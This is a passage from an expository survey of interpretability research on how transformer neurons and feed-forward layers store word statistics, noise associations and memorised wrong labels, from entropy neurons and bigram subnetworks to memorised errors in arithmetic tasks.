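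Some important neurons appear to do nothing when read through the unembedding. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied "entropy neurons" in the last feed-forward layer of several models. The values of these neurons are long vectors, but they point in directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero. GPT-2 small has about a dozen such directions out of 768.

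These neurons work through layer normalisation, which rescales the residual vector just before the unembedding. As a simplified example, suppose that normalisation scales every vector to length 1 and that the unembedding uses the first two of three numbers as the logits. The vector (3, 4, 0) becomes (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the two logits differ by 0.2. If a neuron adds 12 to the third number, the vector (3, 4, 12) becomes about (0.23, 0.31, 0.92), and the difference shrinks to 0.08. The second token still has the higher logit, but its probability is lower than before.

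To confirm the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed neurons at their mean activation, once with normalisation working as usual and once with its scale held constant. Holding the scale constant removed much of the effect of fixing six entropy neurons, but made no significant difference for 100 random ones. One of the six fires when text repeats, which is when the model gives one next word a very high probability. Capping that neuron's activation at its earlier average cut the entropy (spread) of the model's predictions by up to 70%. The neuron holds no word or fact, so it fits poorly with the view of neurons as memories.

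### Neurons against learned features

Because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, researchers often study features trained to be easier to interpret instead. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a layer's output as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A transcoder is trained to approximate the feed-forward layer's output from its input, using units that activate more rarely than the layer's neurons. Neither is part of the original model, so a readable feature might come from the tool rather than the model.

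In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) compared these features with ordinary neurons in five language models, using a standard set of automated tests called SAEBench. They scored the neurons both unchanged and with all but the ten most active set to zero, and added a network with random weights as a baseline. The table gives results for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

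| Test | All neurons | Ten most active | Sparse autoencoder | Random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting activity from a written description | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.782 | 0.679 |
| Detecting a known concept from a few units | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| Separating two correlated concepts | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.170 | 0.004 |
| Splitting one concept over several units (lower is better) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.087 | 0.007 |

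In the description test, a language model summarises what activates a unit, then uses the summary to predict where the unit will fire in new text. Keeping only the ten most active neurons gives a score within 0.01 of the autoencoder's. But the random network scores 0.679, so most of each score requires no training. The full set of neurons scores 0.03 higher than the random network, and the autoencoder 0.10 higher. The autoencoder also does about four times as well at separating correlated concepts, such as gender and profession, although Ye and colleagues consider that measure unstable. Neurons do better at keeping a simple concept in one place.

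One of the researchers looked at the ten strongest texts for each of 50 neurons, 50 autoencoder features and 50 transcoder features, without knowing which kind of unit the texts came from. The researcher saw no clear pattern in 36 of the neurons, 35 of the autoencoder features and 23 of the transcoder features. So although the neurons were "nearly as interpretable" as the autoencoder features, most units of both kinds had no clear pattern. All 160 neurons checked in the Wikipedia model counted as having a pattern, partly because three similar texts were enough there, while this researcher looked for a clear pattern.

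Ye and colleagues compared the output vectors of neurons and transcoder features. Only 5.7% of neurons had a near-identical transcoder feature, and two-thirds of the transcoder's features resembled no neuron. The transcoder might have broken neurons down into simpler parts, or it might have learned features that the layer doesn't use.

Shabalin and Piotrowski have since found evidence for the less flattering explanation. They studied 13 transcoders, accepted looser matches than Ye and colleagues did, and weighted features by how often they fire. By that measure, features that match a single neuron make up from 58% of late-layer activity in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to 83% in the 27-billion-parameter version, but they are rare in early layers. When the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start, most of the features that reappeared matched neurons. These features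 also accounted for nearly all of the similarity between how the transcoder's output and the original layer's output respond to small changes in input.

A neuron with no clear label can still have an identifiable function within a group. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" rather than "has". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice of verb. When they left about 200 neurons active and fixed the rest at their means, the model's preference for the right verb was almost intact. Fixing only those 200 at their means nearly removed it. This behaviour is not a stored fact, and it is not a bigram either, because the noun that determines the verb can be several words back.

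### Neurons for words and word frequencies

Identifying a neuron that responds to one word is easier than showing that a neuron holds a fact, which takes editing experiments like those on "knowledge neurons". In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) surveyed Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters and use ReLU, so each neuron is either on or off. They recorded every time a neuron fired in over five million tokens of varied text, which avoids the problem with top-activating texts.

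They called a neuron a token detector if it fired at least 95% of the time that certain tokens (at most five) appeared, and if those tokens accounted for at least 95% of its firing. The largest model has 5,351 token detectors, about 0.2% of its neurons, all in the first half of the network. Most of them detect variants of one word. For example, a neuron in layer 10 fires for "school", "School" and "schools", and its value promotes "girl", "boy" and "district". One in layer 5 fires for "weather" and promotes "patterns" and "conditions".

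Neurons that detect individual tokens are the clearest case of a key-value memory in a trained language model. The key detects the current token, and the value raises the probability of tokens that often follow it, which is enough for bigram prediction. The detectors in any one layer cover at most 1,500 tokens, but each layer covers mostly tokens that earlier layers don't. Together they cover more than 10,000, about a fifth of the vocabulary.

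Geva and colleagues had examined only the highest-ranked tokens for each value. Voita and colleagues examined the lowest-ranked ones too, and found that more than 80% of the detectors also lower the score of the token that activates them, so the "school" neuron makes the model less likely to predict "school". The residual stream starts as the current token's embedding and has to end as a prediction of the next token, so the model has to remove the current token along the way. Feed-forward layers evidently do some of this by subtraction, even if promotion usually decides which candidate becomes the next word.

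Other neurons in the survey fire only at certain positions, whatever the words are. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten such neurons divide all the positions among them, and their values do not seem to promote any meaningful set of tokens. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons never fired on 20 million tokens of text. These neurons may be useless, or they may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample.

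It is unclear how far the survey's findings apply to other designs. OPT's 350-million-parameter model, which normalises after each layer rather than before it, has no dead neurons and lacks the neurons found in the rest of the family that respond to only a few tokens. Most current models use gated neurons, whose activations are rarely exactly zero.

Phrases are harder to find in single neurons than words are. Voita and colleagues found neurons specialised for sequences of two or three tokens, with more of them in larger models. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 two-token phrases from web text, found the neuron that best signalled each one, and checked whether the text that activated that neuron most strongly contained the phrase. It almost never did, while the best transcoder feature passed the same test for 75.6% of phrases. The two results are compatible, since even thousands of specialised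 neurons would miss most of a random sample of phrases. In Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model with far more neurons, 20.1% of phrases passed.

The same experiment showed that a common method, scoring neurons by how well they detect a phrase, can mislead. The best neurons scored 0.988, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A researcher who looked only at that score would have concluded that these neurons represent the phrases, but other text activates them more strongly than their phrases do.

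The simplest word statistic is how often each token occurs, and an uncertain model tends to fall back on these frequencies. Stolfo and colleagues compared the predictions of Pythia 410M with token counts from its public training data and found neurons in the last feed-forward layer that control this tendency. They fixed each neuron at its mean, then undid only the part of the resulting change that ran along the token-frequency direction. For these "token frequency neurons", undoing that part removed much of the effect that fixing the neuron had on the model's loss.

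Neuron 417 of the last layer shows that a value can be misleading on its own. When the neuron is more active, the model's predictions move towards the overall token frequencies. Yet the neuron's value lowers the scores of common tokens and raises those of rare ones, which suggests the opposite. This happens because the model, on average, predicts common tokens even more often than they occur, so lowering their scores brings its predictions closer to the true frequencies.

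### A bigram model inside the model

Token detectors account for only part of what a model knows about word pairs. Chang and Bergen looked for all of it at once, by searching for a small set of weights that reproduces bigram predictions. The method, continuous sparsification, leaves every weight at its trained value and learns only which ones to keep:

1. Give each weight its own adjustable number, and multiply the weight by a sigmoid of that number, which lies between 0 and 1. Every multiplier starts at 0.5. The embeddings, the unembedding and the normalisation weights are exempt and always stay.
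2. Run web text through the model and adjust the numbers to minimise

   loss = (mismatch with the bigram probabilities) + λ·(average multiplier)

   where a larger λ favours keeping fewer weights.
3. Make the sigmoid steeper at every step, so that the multipliers approach 0 or 1. After 5,000 to 10,000 steps, round them. The weights with a multiplier of 1 form the bigram subnetwork.

Chang and Bergen applied this to eight GPT-2 and Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. They measured how closely each subnetwork's surprisal correlated with that of a true bigram model. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the actual next token. The full Pythia 1B has a correlation of only 0.632, because it also uses earlier context. The best subnetworks reached 0.961 to 0.987.

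In every model, the correlation stopped improving at about 10 million weights, so the bigram subnetwork makes up a smaller share of larger models. The Pythia 1B subnetwork with 0.17% of the eligible weights has 1.4 million of them. This count excludes about 200 million embedding and unembedding weights, all of which the subnetwork uses.

At every stage of training, the first feed-forward layer holds the largest share of the subnetwork. By the end of training, 82.1% of the subnetwork's weights are in feed-forward layers and 17.9% are in attention layers, where most are in the value and output matrices. Since feed-forward layers hold two-thirds of the eligible weights, the search kept feed-forward weights at about 2.3 times the rate of attention weights. The first feed-forward layer is much more overrepresented, because it holds only about 4% of the eligible weights.

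The attention share grows over training, and the bigram information spreads out. Half a million weights gave a correlation of 0.949 after 4,000 training steps but only 0.919 after 143,000. Chang and Bergen suggest that the model partly reuses these weights for subtler predictions.

The first layer of an ordinary model also shifts the representation from the current token toward the next-token prediction, as a bigram predictor would need to. For each layer, the researchers fitted one linear map from its output to the current token's embedding and another to the model's final vector, then measured how much each map rotated its input. In GPT-2 large, the first layer increases the rotation to the current token's embedding from 0 to 56 degrees and reduces the rotation to the final vector from 70 to 46 degrees. The bigram subnetworks reproduce this shift, which is much weaker in random subnetworks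 of the same size.

Given the opening "This is a sentence that", GPT-2 large produced only line breaks without its bigram subnetwork. With a random set of the same size removed instead, it wrote a normal passage about the "right to be forgotten". Chang and Bergen also trained a mask to keep as few weights as possible while preserving the full model's predictions. In Pythia 1B, 38% of the bigram subnetwork was also in this second set, 15 times the overlap expected by chance. Removing either set did similar damage.

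The ablation shows that the model needs these weights, but the damage is too broad to show that they store bigrams. A model that had lost only its bigrams should still be able to copy a name from earlier in the text. This one lost everything, as one would expect if all later layers rely on the first layer's output.

The location of the subnetwork is even weaker evidence. When Chang and Bergen ran their search on an untrained Pythia 1B, whose random weights could not have stored any word statistics, the largest share of the subnetwork was again in the first feed-forward layer. They propose that predicting the next token with a transformer naturally favours that layer, perhaps because early layers receive larger gradients, and that this influences both ordinary training and the search for a mask. If so, the search would have favoured the first feed-forward layer wherever the trained model stored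 its bigrams.

Choosing weights can also store information. The choice of 1.4 million weights out of 805 million can encode about 15 million bits. With no pressure to keep the set small, the mask can encode up to 805 million bits. This helps explain how the search reached a correlation of 0.896 on entirely random weights and almost matched the trained model when trained embeddings were supplied.

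The large effect of the embeddings suggests that they may store the word pairs. In Pythia 1B, the trained embeddings and unembedding reached a correlation of 0.628 on their own and 0.936 with a single linear map between them. The first feed-forward layer in that model may do little more than connect the two, which already contain most of the bigram information. In Pythia 160M, a linear map reached only 0.615, compared with 0.964 for the bigram subnetwork, so the smaller model depends much more on its layers.

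## A small transformer trained with a recurring noise word

Chang and Bergen's search for bigram weights favoured the first feed-forward layer even in an untrained model, so it can't show where a model learns to store such associations. An artificial task gives a cleaner test, because the experimenter decides what the model has to store and what it has to find in the text. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) devised a task that requires both storing and finding in *How Truncating Weights Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, the first version of *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*.

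### The task

The vocabulary consists of the 65 characters in a small collection of Shakespeare's writing, plus one extra token, #, which serves as noise. One character, say "t", is the trigger throughout training. The researchers generate each sequence as follows:

1. Pick one of the 65 characters at random as the target for this sequence.
2. Draw characters one at a time, each according to how often it follows the previous one in Shakespeare.
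3. After every trigger, ignore Shakespeare. Put # with probability α, and the target otherwise.
4. End with the trigger and ask for the next token, which again is # with probability α and the target otherwise.

In the main experiment α is 0.5. If the target is "k", a very short sequence might be

o n t k e r t # a s t k i t

and the next token is "k" or #, with equal probability. In another sequence the target might be "m". The model has to find the target in each new text, but it can learn about # once and for all. Chen and colleagues compare # to the word "the" after "to". This kind of noise differs from random wrong labels, because # is the same every time and a network can learn it as a rule.

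The model has two attention layers, each followed by a feed-forward layer with ReLU. It uses 256-dimensional vectors and sequences of 256 tokens. The researchers trained it by stochastic gradient descent on batches of 512 sequences, computing the loss only on the final prediction. They kept the embeddings and the unembedding at their random starting values. For testing, they set α to 0, so the target follows every trigger.

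Finding the target takes both attention layers. The first adds information about the previous token to each position, so the vector at "k" also records that "t" came before it. At the final "t", the second layer attends to positions with that record and copies the token there. Researchers call this circuit an induction head.

### What the model learned

The full model gives # a probability of about 0.5 on the test sequences. It can't have copied # from the text, because sequences generated with α = 0 contain no #, so the prediction must come from the weights. Removing the second feed-forward layer raised the probability of the target to about 0.98.

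Removing the layer could have this effect without changing recall, because each candidate token's logit is the sum of the two layers' contributions. Wang and Sato (2025) make this explicit in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* by setting the weights of a two-layer transformer by hand. Its attention layers perform recall, and its feed-forward layer has one neuron per token, whose value holds the logarithms of that token's bigram probabilities. If a pair has a bigram probability of 0.1, the feed-forward layer contributes −2.3, which outweighs recall unless the attention output is scaled up.

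The same arithmetic fits the trained model. If recall raises the target's logit by 8 and the feed-forward layer raises #'s logit by 8, while the other characters stay at 0, the target and # each get almost 50% of the probability. Without the feed-forward layer, #'s logit drops back to 0 and the target gets 98%.

Removing the first feed-forward layer, by contrast, made the model predict # with high probability, so recall seems to depend on that layer. Chen and colleagues also trained versions in which one of the two layers was a single matrix with no nonlinearity.

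| First feed-forward layer | Second feed-forward layer | Without the first | Without the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | ReLU | more noise | more often correct |
| ReLU | linear | more often correct | more often correct |
| linear | ReLU | more noise | more often correct |

When the second layer was linear, removing the first layer gave a lower test loss than removing the second. The noise association therefore doesn't always depend on the last layer alone. In this version, it may depend on both layers in sequence, or each layer may store part of it.

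The model learns to predict the noise token # before it learns to find the target, even though finding the target reduces the loss more. Within about five training steps, it predicts # with a probability close to 1. Only later does it start to find the target, and the probability of # settles near one half. An untrained model that gives all 66 tokens equal probability has a loss of 4.19. Learning only that # comes up half the time lowers the loss to 2.78, and finding the target as well lowers it to 0.69.

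Models learn simple associations early but can keep improving at them later in training. In Pythia 1B, Chang and Bergen found that the bigram subnetwork became most accurate more than two thousand steps after the full model's predictions were closest to bigrams.

### Why the feed-forward layer learns the noise first

Chen and colleagues explain the order by analysing the first step of gradient descent. Their Theorem 1 concerns a simplified model with one attention layer and a feed-forward layer that is a single matrix. Both parts start at zero and contribute separately to the logits. Each part has a margin for #, which is the logit it gives # minus the highest logit it gives any character. After one step on a large enough sample, the margins are approximately

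feed-forward: η₁·α

attention: η₂·α/N

where N is the number of characters, and η₁ and η₂ are the learning rates of the two parts. With α = 0.5, N = 65 and both learning rates equal to 1, the feed-forward margin is 0.5 and the attention margin is 0.008.

The factor of N arises because the feed-forward matrix and attention receive different inputs, and a gradient step affects a new input only to the extent that it overlaps with the training inputs. The feed-forward matrix receives only the final token, which is always the trigger, so the overlap is 1. Attention hasn't yet learned to favor any position, so it averages all 256. If all 65 characters were equally common, each would make up about 1/65 of the average, and two such averages would overlap by 65 × (1/65)², or 1/65. In the Shakespeare text, some characters are much more common than others, which increases the overlap and makes the gap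 smaller in the actual experiment.

In their abstract, Chen and colleagues name "noise in the gradients" as a key factor, meaning sampling error rather than the # token. Theorem 1 guarantees a reliable feed-forward margin with a number of examples that grows only logarithmically with N, while the guarantee for attention requires on the order of N examples.

But such a guarantee gives only an upper bound on the sampling error, and the actual error can be much smaller. The proof's formulas for the variance of each gradient suggest a different explanation. The two gradients are almost equally reliable relative to their size, and differ mainly in how large they are. For the feed-forward matrix's link from the trigger to #, a single example's gradient has a mean size of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.50. For the value matrix's link from a given character to #, the mean is 65 times smaller,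 at 0.0077, and the standard deviation is 0.0094. Averaging over a batch of 512 reduces the error to about 4% of the mean for the feed-forward matrix and 5% for the value matrix.

If size is what matters, the result depends on the learning rates. Chen and colleagues note that attention can also learn to predict # reliably if its learning rate is about N times higher and the sample is large enough. The theorem explains why the feed-forward layer, more than attention, learns to predict # when both have the same learning rate.

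### How attention learns to skip the noise

The key and query weights, which determine the positions the model attends to, can't learn anything in the first step because the value matrix is still zero, so changing the attention pattern has no effect on the output. In the simplified model, the first useful updates are of order 1 for the feed-forward matrix, 1/N for the value matrix and 1/N² for the key and query weights. With N = 65 characters, these are 1, 1/65 and 1/4,225, ignoring constant factors.

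The model learns recall even later when sequences are long. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied a minimal recall task and found that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length. The feed-forward layer doesn't have to search the context, because it can learn its association from the last token alone.

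Theorem 2 in Chen and colleagues' paper describes what happens once the feed-forward matrix gives # the right probability. The remaining error concerns only which character is the target. When α is 0.5, the target appears about 1.5 times as often in its own sequence as other characters do, so the value matrix learns to make each character in the text raise its own score. The key and query weights can then reduce the error by favouring positions just after a trigger, especially those that hold the target. A # in such a position gives no clue to the target, so attending to it reduces the error less.

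The theorem shows that one gradient step creates both preferences. The preference for positions after a trigger is at least of order 1/N³, and the further preference for the target over # is at least of order 1/N⁴. With N = 65 characters, 1/N⁴ is about 6 in 100 million. These bounds establish the direction of the first step, but not how strong the preferences become.

In one experiment, the researchers first trained the two-layer model on sequences without noise, and its second attention layer learned to attend to every token that follows a trigger. When they continued training on sequences with noise, the layer stopped attending to # and attended only to the targets.

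The model could have predicted # about as often without storing the association. About half the tokens that follow a trigger are #, so a model that gave all of them equal attention would also tend to predict # about half the time. Storing the noise still has an advantage, because a sequence of 256 tokens would contain only about four triggers if characters were equally common, which is too few to estimate α well.

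The proof assumes unlimited data, embeddings at right angles to one another, and a feed-forward layer that keeps the probability of # at exactly α. It also requires α to be below about 0.38, but the experiment used 0.5.

Chen and colleagues also assume that # is rarer than other tokens, since it appears only after triggers. In a separate argument about the earliest steps, they derive the avoidance of # from this rarity, and they point out that the argument would give the opposite result if # were more common. That limits the comparison with English, where "the" is the most frequent word.

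### What the design favours

Chen and colleagues define a distributional association as a prediction that depends only on the last token, mainly because this simplifies the analysis. A feed-forward layer is well suited to learning such a prediction, while recall requires attention, so part of the result follows from the definitions. The experiment also shows that the feed-forward layer learns the noise and the second attention layer does not, which doesn't follow from the definitions.

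The definition also leaves out most of what people mean by a model's knowledge. Chen and colleagues count completing "Paul Citroen is a native speaker of" as a reasoning problem, because the model must combine the subject with the relation to answer "Dutch", while "of" alone might suggest "the". They acknowledge that this could also be seen as retrieving a stored association. Their small experiment provides evidence about where the model stores word statistics, but not about where it stores facts like this one.

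Even as a test of word statistics, the task is unusually easy for the feed-forward layer. The final token is always the trigger, and only the final prediction counts towards the loss, so the model never has to learn that # is unlikely after other characters. When the researchers fed each token's embedding to the second feed-forward layer, the layer strongly promoted # every time. It had learned a general preference for # rather than a bigram from "t" to #, and adding a constant to the logit of # would have almost the same effect.

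Chen and colleagues also tested real bigrams by training models to predict the next character in Shakespeare's text from the current one. They kept the total number of parameters fixed but varied the split between attention and feed-forward layers, and chose the best learning rate for each model. After 100 steps, models with fewer feed-forward parameters had a higher loss. This supports the claim that feed-forward layers learn bigrams quickly, though the models weren't trained long enough to show what either kind of layer could eventually store.

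Because its embeddings were fixed, the small model could not store the noise in them. Pythia 1B may use its embeddings to store word pairs. The main version of the small model also depends on its last feed-forward layer, whereas Chang and Bergen's bigram subnetworks depend mainly on the first.

The preference for feed-forward layers extends to a harder task and deeper models. Chen and colleagues modelled the task on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is the name that appears only once. The trigger appears three times before the end of the sequence, followed twice by a distractor and once by the target, so the model has to work out which of the two is less common. During training, the correct answer is again # with probability α. In models with three to seven layers, removing the last feed-forward layer always improved test accuracy.

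They repeated the experiment with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, which should reduce any advantage that comes only from larger gradients. Keeping just 1% of the singular pieces in the last feed-forward layer's input matrix still greatly improved the three- and four-layer models, so the noise appears to have depended on that layer under Adam too. The five-layer model failed to train. They also report similar tendencies in Pythia and mixed results from truncating Phi-3 and Llama.

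### The same task without feed-forward layers

Theory gives no reason to think that attention cannot store distributional associations, so a model without feed-forward layers might still learn the noise. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) analyses transformers with only attention layers and a final linear layer. The weights of these models can learn to match a token with its earlier occurrences, which is useful for recall, or to map a token to a partner memorised during training. The two solutions compete, and the statistics of the training data influence which one the model learns.

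Chen and colleagues trained their two-layer model without feed-forward layers, then truncated part of the first attention layer's value matrix. Keeping the strongest 5% of its 256 singular components, or 12, made the model slightly more likely to predict the target. Keeping 1%, or two, ruined its performance. They infer that the value matrix may hold both the noise association and information needed for recall. The improvement was much smaller than the one from removing a feed-forward layer in the other models, so attention appears to separate the noise association from that information less cleanly.

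Their Theorem 3 describes how one matrix could hold both. It simplifies the task to a linear associative memory, in which each input character should return itself with probability 1 − α and # with probability α. In an example with two characters, "a" and "b", the trained matrix might give these logits:

| Input | a | b | # |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2.3 | −3.7 | 1.4 |
| b | −3.7 | 2.3 | 1.4 |

The correct character gets a probability of 71% and # gets 29%. The matrix is the sum of two pieces. The stronger one, with a singular value of 6, adds 3 to the logit of the correct character, subtracts 3 from that of the wrong one, and leaves # unchanged. The weaker one, with a singular value of about 2.4, subtracts 0.7 from the logits of both characters and adds 1.4 to that of #, whatever the input. Truncation removes the weaker piece, which raises the probability of the correct character to 95% and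 lowers that of # to 5%.

Chen and colleagues proved this for two characters, starting from zero weights, with α between 0.2 and 0.4. As training continues, the full matrix predicts # with probability α. The truncated matrix predicts it with a probability that shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the training time, so training 100 times longer cuts that probability to a tenth. In 20 runs with three characters, random embeddings and α = 0.03, removing the weakest piece usually lowered the loss on clean answers as well.

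Truncation works here because the noise happens to be in the weakest piece. Chen and colleagues say the result extends easily to more characters, but warn that with many characters the noise piece may not be the weakest, depending on α. For example, with the main experiment's values of 65 characters and α = 0.5, the correct character and # need equal logits. Gradient descent starting from zero keeps the logits for each input summing to zero, so a typical solution gives 6.4 to the correct character, 6.4 to # and −0.2 to each of the other 64. The correct character and # then each get a probability of about 48%.

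In that solution, the pieces that distinguish one character from another each have a singular value of 6.6. The noise piece acts on all 65 inputs in the same way, which raises its singular value to 52. Keeping only the pieces with the largest singular values would therefore preserve the noise and destroy the recall.

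## How networks fit wrong labels

A network can learn the noise word in Chen and colleagues' task as a single association, but it has to store random wrong labels one by one.

Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, give a formula for how much information a network must store to reproduce wrong labels. They trained a feed-forward network on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, in one case with 20% of the labels wrong and spread evenly over the nine other digits. To reproduce every label, a network needs about 43,000 bits to encode which 12,000 images are mislabelled and another 38,000 to encode which wrong digit each one has, or 6.8 bits per wrong label. Their network has 669,706 parameters, so this takes only 0.12 bits per parameter, far below the two bits or so that some trained transformers hold. After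 200 epochs, the network reproduced the wrong labels of 98% of the mislabelled images.

Fitting the wrong labels in the training set did not help the network predict wrong labels for new images. Across noise rates, its predictions contained 86% to 94% of the available information about the wrong training labels. For test images with freshly drawn wrong labels, they contained 1% to 3%, which Baygorrea and Gomes attribute to bias in the estimate.

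Wrong labels that follow a pattern behave more like the noise word. The researchers relabelled 40% of the images with the next digit up. After one epoch, the network predicted that next digit for 21% of the mislabelled images. It would have scored 19% if it could not distinguish mislabelled images from the rest, so it had learned the shared error before it memorised individual cases. When the same share of labels was wrong but the errors were evenly spread, the figure was 0.8%.

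Wrong labels can share a pattern even when they are chosen at random. When every training label was wrong, the network's accuracy on new images fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing, because it had learned that the label is never the right digit. When the labels were drawn at random from all ten digits, accuracy was 10.1%. These labels were also harder to fit, and the network had memorised 86% of them by the end of training, compared with 96% of the always-wrong ones.

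Language models show a similar contrast. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained transformers on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. A model that only matched these frequencies would split probability equally between the correct solution and all the possible errors combined. With random errors, an 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 59% of this probability. With a single false rule applied consistently, it gave the correct solution 49%. The advantage against random errors is modest, and smaller models did not show it on this data. One consistent false rule of a different design also received somewhat less probability than the correct solution, so consistency alone does not determine the outcome.

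### Right answers under the wrong ones

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, studied how a transformer stores wrong answers to questions it could work out. They trained a four-layer model on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers. In 5% of the sums, they replaced the answer with a random number that differed from the correct one in every digit. For example, the model might see 3012 + 2473 = 7143 instead of 5485.

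By training step 4,000, the model gave the right answer to nearly 100% of the mislabelled sums, even though it had never seen those answers. After step 5,000, it began to give the wrong answers from its training labels instead. By the end of training, it gave almost all of those wrong answers and still solved new sums almost perfectly.

These accuracies are for the first digit of the answer, which largely determines the rest. When the researchers gave the model the correct first digit for a sum it had memorised with a wrong answer, it produced the rest of the correct answer almost perfectly.

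The trained model still computes the right digit before it outputs the wrong one. Du and colleagues used the "logit lens", which applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to the residual stream partway through the network. The model has four layers, numbered from 0. After layer 2, the stream gave the right first digit for about 50% of the mislabelled sums and the memorised wrong digit for about 10%. After layer 3, the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%. A half-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained from scratch on the sums, showed the same sequence.

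The other task asks questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" The training text states separately that Drew is Adam's mentor and that Drew has a crush on Helen, so the model can answer by first finding Drew, the "bridge entity". Again, 5% of the training answers were wrong. A model that has memorised a wrong answer to the whole question can give it without first finding Drew.

Yet removing Drew from the residual stream also lowered the probability that the model gave to memorised answers, especially at layer 2, though the probability of right answers to new questions fell more. The researchers trained linear probes to identify the bridge entity and deleted the directions that the probes used, repeating this until a new probe scored below 10%. Some of the damage may come from how much was deleted rather than from what it encoded. A probe that distinguishes 20 people can use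 up to 20 directions, and the procedure took up to three rounds, so it may have deleted as many as 60 of the stream's 256 dimensions, whereas the two control deletions removed one direction each.

### What attention and feed-forward layers contribute

Du and colleagues next disabled the attention heads that mattered most, by forcing each token to attend only to itself. In the addition model, two heads in the first layer read the thousands digits of both numbers, and two others read the hundreds digits. Disabling the thousands heads badly damaged the model's ability to calculate new sums and harmed memorised answers less. Disabling the hundreds heads harmed memorised answers about as much as disabling the thousands heads did, but barely affected new sums.

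The difference makes sense. The first digit of a sum depends on the thousands digits and on whether the hundreds carry over. To recall a wrong answer, however, the model must tell one particular sum from similar ones, and every digit helps it do so.

In the two-hop model, disabling any of the important heads also damaged new answers more than memorised ones. Du and colleagues conclude that the model spreads its memory of a wrong answer over many inputs and intermediate results, instead of looking it up with an exact key. But the associative memories described earlier can also work with an incomplete key. If a stored key is the sum of four equally strong vectors at right angles, an input that lacks one of them still produces a match three-quarters as strong, which may be enough to retrieve the right entry. The experiment is therefore evidence against a lookup that fails whenever part of the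 key is missing, but not against key-value memory in general.

The most direct evidence about feed-forward layers comes from comparing the addition model before and after it memorised the wrong answers. One neuron fires for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. When the model memorised 3536 + 4028 as 6108 instead of the correct 7564, the neuron's activation for this sum fell from 2.07 to 0.18. For other sums the neuron kept much the same pattern, with more irregularities. The researchers call these small exceptions "outlier heuristics".

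They then ran the finished model, replacing the activations of one feed-forward layer at a time with those from the earlier version. In the later layers, this sharply reduced the memorised answers' scores but barely affected new sums. It mattered much less in the early layers, where even activations from an unrelated sum did little damage.

So the later feed-forward layers carry the signal that replaces the right digit with the wrong one. The test doesn't show that their weights alone store it, because their neurons respond to what attention brings to the final position, and attention's weights also changed as the model memorised. Du and colleagues did not make the corresponding swap for attention layers.

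### A feed-forward network by itself

A feed-forward network without attention has to store the rule and the exceptions in the same few matrices. The usual test is modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, 60 + 70 gives 17, because the count returns to 0 after 112.

A network can solve this with waves. Suppose it gives each candidate answer c the score

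cos(2π·1·(a + b − c)/113) + cos(2π·2·(a + b − c)/113) + … + cos(2π·56·(a + b − c)/113)

For the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so all 56 cosines equal 1 and the score is 56. For any other answer, the cosines sum to −0.5. A neuron can contribute to one of these cosines if its input weights for the numbers 0 to 112 trace a cosine wave. It adds a wave for a to a wave for b and squares the result, which produces, among other terms, a wave in a + b. Its output weights must follow a wave of the same frequency, with a phase (starting point) equal to the sum of the two input phases.

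Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, used this solution to separate the rule from the exceptions. They trained a network of 500 neurons that square their input on sums modulo 97, with wrong labels on 35% of the training examples. The network fitted all the labels and still solved new sums with nearly 100% accuracy. Only some of its neurons had wave-like weights. Deleting the least wave-like neurons first lowered accuracy on the wrong labels but not on the other examples. When the most wave-like neurons were deleted first, the network lost the rule but still reproduced the wrong labels.

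With more noise and ReLU neurons, the division is less clean. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks of up to 4,097 neurons on half of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113, with up to 80% of the labels wrong. At that noise rate the network's own answers to new sums were poor, so it seemed not to have learned addition. To check, the researchers filtered each neuron:

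1. Split the neuron's output weights into waves of different frequencies and find the strongest.
2. Keep only that frequency in the output weights and in both sets of input weights.
3. Put everything else into a second network.

The filtered network solved new sums almost perfectly. The second network kept much of the original's ability to reproduce the wrong labels and contributed little to solving new sums.

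A network can learn addition even when four labels in five are wrong, because the wrong labels are spread across 112 different answers. Each wrong answer has a probability of about 0.7%, so the right answer, at 20%, is still 28 times as common as any one of them.

Although the filter was designed around the known solution, it probably uncovered the rule rather than creating it, whereas Chang and Bergen's search could assemble bigram predictions from untrained weights. The filter chooses a frequency for each neuron but leaves the phases as training set them. Liu and Lu found that these phases approximately satisfied the condition for addition, which random weights would not do. When they replaced ReLU with squaring after training as another check, accuracy on new sums stayed the same or improved, and accuracy on the wrong labels fell.

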